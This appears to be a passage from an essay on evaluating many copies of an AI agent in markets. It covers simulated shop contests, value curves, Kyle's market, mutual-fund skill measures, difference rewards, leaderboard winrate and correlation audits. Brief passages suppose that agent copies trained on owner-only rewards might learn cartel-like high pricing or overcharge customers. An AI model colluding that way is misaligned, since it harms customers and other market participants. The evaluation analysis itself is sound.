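Over ten runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro made an average profit of about $36,600 and Gemini 2.5 Flash about $26,100. Together they earned just over half of the total profit, while the typical model made less than $2,000. Most of the difference came from the auctions, because a shop that failed to win stock had nothing to sell. Profit margins shrank over time for many models, and their slogans became more alike. Zheng and colleagues attribute the shrinking margins to competition and imitation, but they did not test this by changing the number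 of competitors, which stayed at twenty.

Every shop also used a different model, so the results rank the models in one mix and do not show how any of them would do against its own copies. Researchers could measure that by running the model under test in one shop, then five, ten and all twenty, and recording its average profit each time. Each run requires 360 decisions from language models, because each of the twenty shops bids twice and sets its prices once, and this is repeated six times. Ten runs at each of the four levels would take 14,400 decisions, which would cost far less than an experiment across cities.

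The test result would depend on which models the copies replaced. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with a weaker model would make competition easier, while replacing Qwen3 30B, which never sold anything, would probably make it harder. A useful test would replace the kinds of competitors the agent is likely to displace in practice.

The simulated customers may be unrealistic as well. Zheng and colleagues assumed that 40 percent of buyers cared mainly about price and 30 percent about ethics. The buyers also did not remember earlier purchases, so a shop that disappointed its customers lost no repeat business. The paper tested only one set of market conditions, so its ranking might change if stock were plentiful or the contest lasted longer.

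### Checking a simulation against real markets

Kim, Salemi and colleagues suggest ways to check whether a simulated marketplace is realistic. Researchers could compare its ranking of models with real market shares or download counts. They could also make one model slower and see whether it loses users, as expected.

The choice of opponents affects whether scores can be compared from year to year. If all the agents submitted in a given year compete with one another, an agent's score depends on which other agents entered. Testing every agent against the same fixed opponents makes scores comparable across years, but those opponents may resemble the real market less over time.

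Researchers could test a simulation by using it to predict the results of a two-stage experiment before running the experiment. This would be a stronger check than matching real market shares, which would not show that the simulation gets the effects of adoption right. In the invented example, researchers would set the simulation to 10 and 80 percent adoption and see whether it predicted the fall in users' earnings from 12.9 to 10.2 and in non-users' earnings from 9.9 to 7.2. A simulation that reproduced only users' constant advantage of 3.0 would miss the fall in both groups' earnings. If the simulation predicted all four figures well, developers would have better reason to trust it at levels of adoption that would be too expensive or harmful to create in real cities.

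## What an evaluation of many agents should report

Testing an agent at several levels of adoption produces many numbers rather than a single score, and different people need different ones. A buyer wants to know what one more copy would earn, while a stock exchange may care more about how all the copies together affect prices. Six quantities cover most of these needs.

| Quantity | What it measures | Decision it informs |
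|---|---|---|
| Value curve | What each copy earns when n copies are active | Whether to buy the agent, given how many others are likely to use it |
| Marginal contribution | How one more copy changes the owners' combined gain | How many copies a single owner should run |
| Spillover | What people who do not use the agent gain or lose | Whether a regulator or marketplace should limit its use |
| Break-even adoption share | The share of participants at which the net gain from using the agent reaches zero | Whether to build a business that needs the agent to keep its advantage |
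| Effective number of agents | How many independent agents the group is worth | Whether to pay for a second, different model |
| Losses in bad states | What the copies lose together when, for example, they all have to sell at once | How much to borrow and how much cash to keep |

### Whether a second copy is worthwhile

In the one-round version of Kyle's market, one informed copy earns 0.500 and two copies together earn 0.471 (in units of s). The second copy therefore has a marginal contribution of −0.029, but it raises the share of private information reflected in the price from 50 to 67 percent. The table shows who gains and who loses from adding the second copy when s is $1 million, before subtracting the cost of running it.

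| Affected party | Change when a second owner adds a copy |
|---|---|
| First owner | −$264,000 |
| Second owner | +$236,000 |
| Noise traders | +$29,000 |
| Market makers | $0 |

A company that owned both copies would lose money by running the second, even if it cost nothing to run. A separate owner would run it at any cost below $236,000. Apart from rounding, the trading gains and losses add up to zero, so the second copy benefits everyone as a group only if a more accurate share price is worth more than the copy costs to run. Trading profits don't measure this benefit, because it goes to people such as a lender who uses the share price to judge a company's health.

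Whether another copy is worth running also depends on how many are already running. If each copy costs $10,000, separate owners will keep adding them until there are 20. The second copy adds 17 percentage points to the information in the price, while the twentieth adds about 0.2. Reporting only the owners' combined profit would make even the second copy look harmful, and reporting only the accuracy of prices would make even the twentieth look worthwhile.

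### Why a low return need not mean low skill

Competition can make a good agent look like a bad one. Economists have faced this problem with mutual funds, which on average do not beat the market after fees and rarely keep doing well after a good period. Many economists concluded that the managers who did well had been lucky.

*Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (Berk and Green, 2004) showed that investors could fail to beat an index fund even when their managers are skilled. When a fund does well, investors give it more money. A larger fund moves prices more when it trades and has to spread its research more thinly, so its return falls. Money keeps arriving until investors expect to earn no more than they would from an index fund. Berk and Green fitted this model to data on how long funds survive and how investors respond to performance, and estimated that about 80 percent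 of managers could earn more than their fee on the first dollar they invested.

That figure depends on the model. Farnsworth (2025), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, argues that Berk and Green mishandled changes in a fund's size that come from its investment returns, and offers a different model.

Berk and van Binsbergen (2014), in *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry*, proposed a measure of skill that takes size into account:

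value added = return above the benchmark, before fees × sum managed

They illustrate this with Peter Lynch, who managed Fidelity's Magellan fund. In his first five years, he beat the benchmark by 2 percent a month on about $40 million, so his value added was $0.8 million a month. In his last five years, he beat it by only 0.2 percent a month, but the fund had grown to more than $10 billion, so his value added rose to more than $20 million a month.

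The same arithmetic applies to copies of an agent. Suppose each copy manages $100 million. A single copy beats the benchmark by 5 percent a year, and each additional copy lowers every copy's return by one percentage point.

| Copies | Return above benchmark | Gain per copy | Total gain | Marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| 2 | 4% | $4 million | $8 million | $3 million |
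| 3 | 3% | $3 million | $9 million | $1 million |
| 4 | 2% | $2 million | $8 million | −$1 million |
| 5 | 1% | $1 million | $5 million | −$3 million |
| 6 | 0% | $0 | $0 | −$5 million |

A single owner would stop at three copies. Each would earn less than a lone copy, but together they would earn almost twice as much as one. If the copies belong to separate owners, more will join until the return is close to zero. A researcher who measured the agent at that point would find no return and no value added, although the agent could still earn 5 percent alone.

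Value added works better for mutual funds because one manager controls how much money the strategy uses. A manager who attracts too much money can put the excess in an index fund. Investors' returns after fees still fall to zero, but the manager still earns as much as possible from the research. Nobody has that control over copies with separate owners, so an evaluation needs to report v(1) as well as the total.

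Berk and van Binsbergen studied about 6,000 American funds from 1977 to 2011. The average fund added $3.2 million a year, but the median fund lost about $20,000 a month and only 43 percent added value. In *Skill, Scale, and Value Creation in the Mutual Fund Industry*, Barras, Gagliardini and Scaillet corrected for the noise in such estimates. They estimated that, among funds from 1975 to 2019, 83 percent could beat the benchmark on their first dollar and 60 percent added value. Even so, 63 percent left their investors with less than the benchmark after fees.

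Barras and colleagues also found that the funds with the best ideas tended to lose the most as they grew. If the same is true of AI agents, a developer who picks the agent that scores highest in isolation will often pick one whose value falls quickly as copies are added.

### Crediting an agent with what it adds

Developers can also use marginal contribution to train agents. A *difference reward* gives each agent credit only for what it changes:

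difference reward = group's result with the agent − group's result without it

*Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* (Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, 1999) tested this reward on a crowding problem. Each week, 168 agents each chose one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with y visitors was worth y × e^(−y/6) to the group, a value that peaks at six visitors. Since every agent had to choose a night, the best plan was to send six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh.

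This plan fails if visitors split the value of their night equally. An agent from the crowded night can earn 0.31 by moving to a night with six visitors, and almost nothing by staying. But its arrival lowers the value of the night it joins from 2.21 to 2.18, so the difference reward for moving is about −0.03, and an agent trained on that reward learns to stay on the crowded night.

| What each agent received | Group's weekly result after 2,000 weeks |
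|---|---|
| An equal share of its night's value | 3.25 |
| The whole group's result | 6.01 |
| Its difference reward | 13.05 |

Giving every agent the whole group's result eventually worked just as well, but the agents took more than 30 times as long to learn. With 168 agents choosing at once, the total gave each one little information about the effect of its own choice.

Researchers usually calculate a difference reward by removing the agent and leaving everyone else's actions unchanged. This can give the wrong answer in a market. With two copies in Kyle's market, total profit is 0.471. If one copy disappears while the other copy and the market makers behave as before, total profit stays the same, so the difference reward is zero. If they adjust to its absence, total profit rises to 0.500, so the missing copy's marginal contribution is −0.029. An evaluator should therefore rerun the market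 without the copy and let the remaining participants adapt.

The result also depends on whom the group includes. If it includes only the agents' owners, difference rewards could teach competing copies to keep prices high, as a cartel does. If it also includes customers and other traders, the evaluation would count their losses too.

### How a ranking changes what developers build

Developers build models partly to do well on the measures that buyers watch. Many leaderboards rank AI models by *winrate*, which is how often people choose a model's answer over a rival's. *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility* (Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) showed that ranking by winrate can encourage developers to make their models too similar.

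In their theory, users can choose a different model for each task but sometimes choose badly. If two models' answers are worth A and B, then in the simplest version

chance of choosing the first model = e^A / (e^A + e^B)

Suppose an existing model's answers are worth 5 on each of two tasks, and a developer can divide 12 points of skill between those tasks in a new model. *Weighted winrate*, which Donahue and Raghavan propose as an alternative, multiplies the chance that users choose an answer by what the answer is worth. The last column shows how much the new model adds to the total value users get from the two tasks.

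| New model's skill on each task | Average winrate | Average weighted winrate | Users' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 73% | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| 12 and 0 | 50% | 6.0 | 7.0 |

The model that is slightly better at both tasks has the higher winrate. Users would gain much more from the specialist, because they could still use the old model for the other task. Once a model wins nearly every comparison on a task, further improvement hardly raises its winrate, though it still makes the answers more useful. Weighted winrate counts that improvement, so the specialist scores higher.

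Winrate sometimes rewards specialization. With only 8 points, the new model would win 27 percent of the time if it divided them equally and 48 percent if it put them all into one task. Winrate pushes models toward sameness when a newcomer is strong enough to compete on every task, or when two existing rivals make small improvements. Each rival can gain users only by taking them from the other, so both gain most by improving on the task where the contest is closest.

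Weighted winrate requires people to rate how good an answer is, which is harder than choosing the better of two. It also gives a developer no reason to keep a model from answering questions it handles badly, even though poor answers can distract users from good ones. Suppose the best answer is worth 5 and a rival's answer improves from 1 to 4. Users then choose the rival's answer 27 percent of the time instead of 2 percent, and the average value they receive falls from 4.9 to 4.7.

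Donahue and Raghavan also constructed a case in which weighted winrate leads to worse improvements than ordinary winrate. This did not happen for any pair of models in their test on real benchmark scores, but they excluded GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which beat the others on most tasks.

Real leaderboards have not made models interchangeable. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) adds a reason that developers might stay different, since each can improve some skills more easily than its rivals can. The paper examines ratings of 422 models on the leaderboard LM Arena from March 2024 to September 2026. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the top and tenth-ranked models shrank by 53 percent. But after adjustment for overall strength, developers' strengths and weaknesses were about as similar as would be expected by chance. Some differences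 also lasted, such as Cohere's relative strength in creative writing.

These results are consistent with the evidence that models share mistakes, because two models can have different strengths across broad categories and still choose the same wrong answer to a particular question. Raman and colleagues also report that the "effective number" of developers on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. This number measures how evenly usage is spread across developers. Ten developers with equal usage would count as ten even if their models always made the same mistakes, so this measure cannot replace an effective number based on correlations.

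### Objections to testing populations

A developer cannot know in advance how many copies will be active, so it makes sense to publish a curve instead of a single forecast and let buyers apply their own expectations. Buyers should average the values on the curve, not the number of copies. If a buyer in Kyle's market thinks two or ten copies are equally likely, the expected profit per copy is about $132,000. The profit per copy at six copies, the average number, is only $58,000.

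The developer can also influence adoption through the agent's price. A lower price raises the break-even share, as in the Grossman-Stiglitz model, so a useful report would give this share at several prices.

Simulating a large population can take a lot of computing, but a small test may reveal a steep decline. Suppose the standard deviation of one copy's profit between runs in Kyle's market equaled a lone copy's average profit. With about 29 runs of one copy and 29 of two, the fall in profit per copy would be twice its standard error. A small test can still miss a limit that only a larger group reaches, such as the server with room for six jobs, so the developer should also test the largest likely number of copies.

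Developers could manipulate these tests too, for example by choosing weak opponents. Rankings add another problem, because a model's position depends partly on the other models. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) shows that a model's average winrate can fall while its own scores stay the same, because a rival has moved above it. An independent evaluator could choose the opponents and publish actual profits alongside any ranking. Reporting spillover would also help expose copies that raise their combined profit by overcharging customers.

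The most serious objection is that a developer has little reason to publish a falling curve when the score for a single copy looks better. But a developer whose agent loses little value as copies are added does have a reason, and buyers may then become suspicious of rivals that publish nothing. This pressure works only if buyers know to ask for the curve and developers measure it in comparable ways.

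Publishing a falling curve could even help a developer that limits sales. In the earlier example of copies that manage $100 million each, a buyer would pay up to $3 million a year for a copy if they were sure that only three would ever run, but nothing if they expected six. The developer could therefore earn up to $9 million a year by publishing the curve and promising to stop at three, provided buyers could check that it kept its promise.

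### Who could run the tests

No single company has all the information needed for this evaluation. An AI developer can test copies in a simulation and can usually see how many customers use its model, but not what their trades earn. Each customer knows its own profit but not how many rivals use the same model. An exchange can see whether accounts buy and sell together, but may not know which accounts use AI. A financial regulator could require all three to share what they know.

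Regulators already track the risks that banks and funds share, as well as each firm's own risks. Ross and colleagues propose similar audits for AI, called *population-level correlation audits*, which would measure how similarly many agents behave. They argue that a firm has a reason to use the most capable model available, even when a more varied population would be better for everyone. The harm from sameness falls partly on other firms, so a voluntary audit might change little.

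Such an audit would also have to find out why agents behave alike. In Ross and colleagues' theory, some similarity comes from the model and some from a shared environment, such as the same news. Suppose the model accounts for 40 percent of the variation in agents' orders, the shared environment for 30 percent and differences between individual agents for the rest. Copies of one model would then have a correlation of 0.7, and even a huge number of them would count as only 1.4 independent agents. Agents built on unrelated models would have a correlation of 0.3 and could count as up to 3.3. Using more models would help, but it could not raise the number above 3.3 while all the agents read the same news.

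A high correlation between agents' orders isn't necessarily harmful, since similar agents with sound information can make prices more accurate. An audit should therefore compare the orders in ordinary conditions and in bad ones, including a sudden price fall that triggers the agents' risk rules. It should also record how much money the agents lose, because a lender can't judge from the correlation alone whether a fund could survive the losses.
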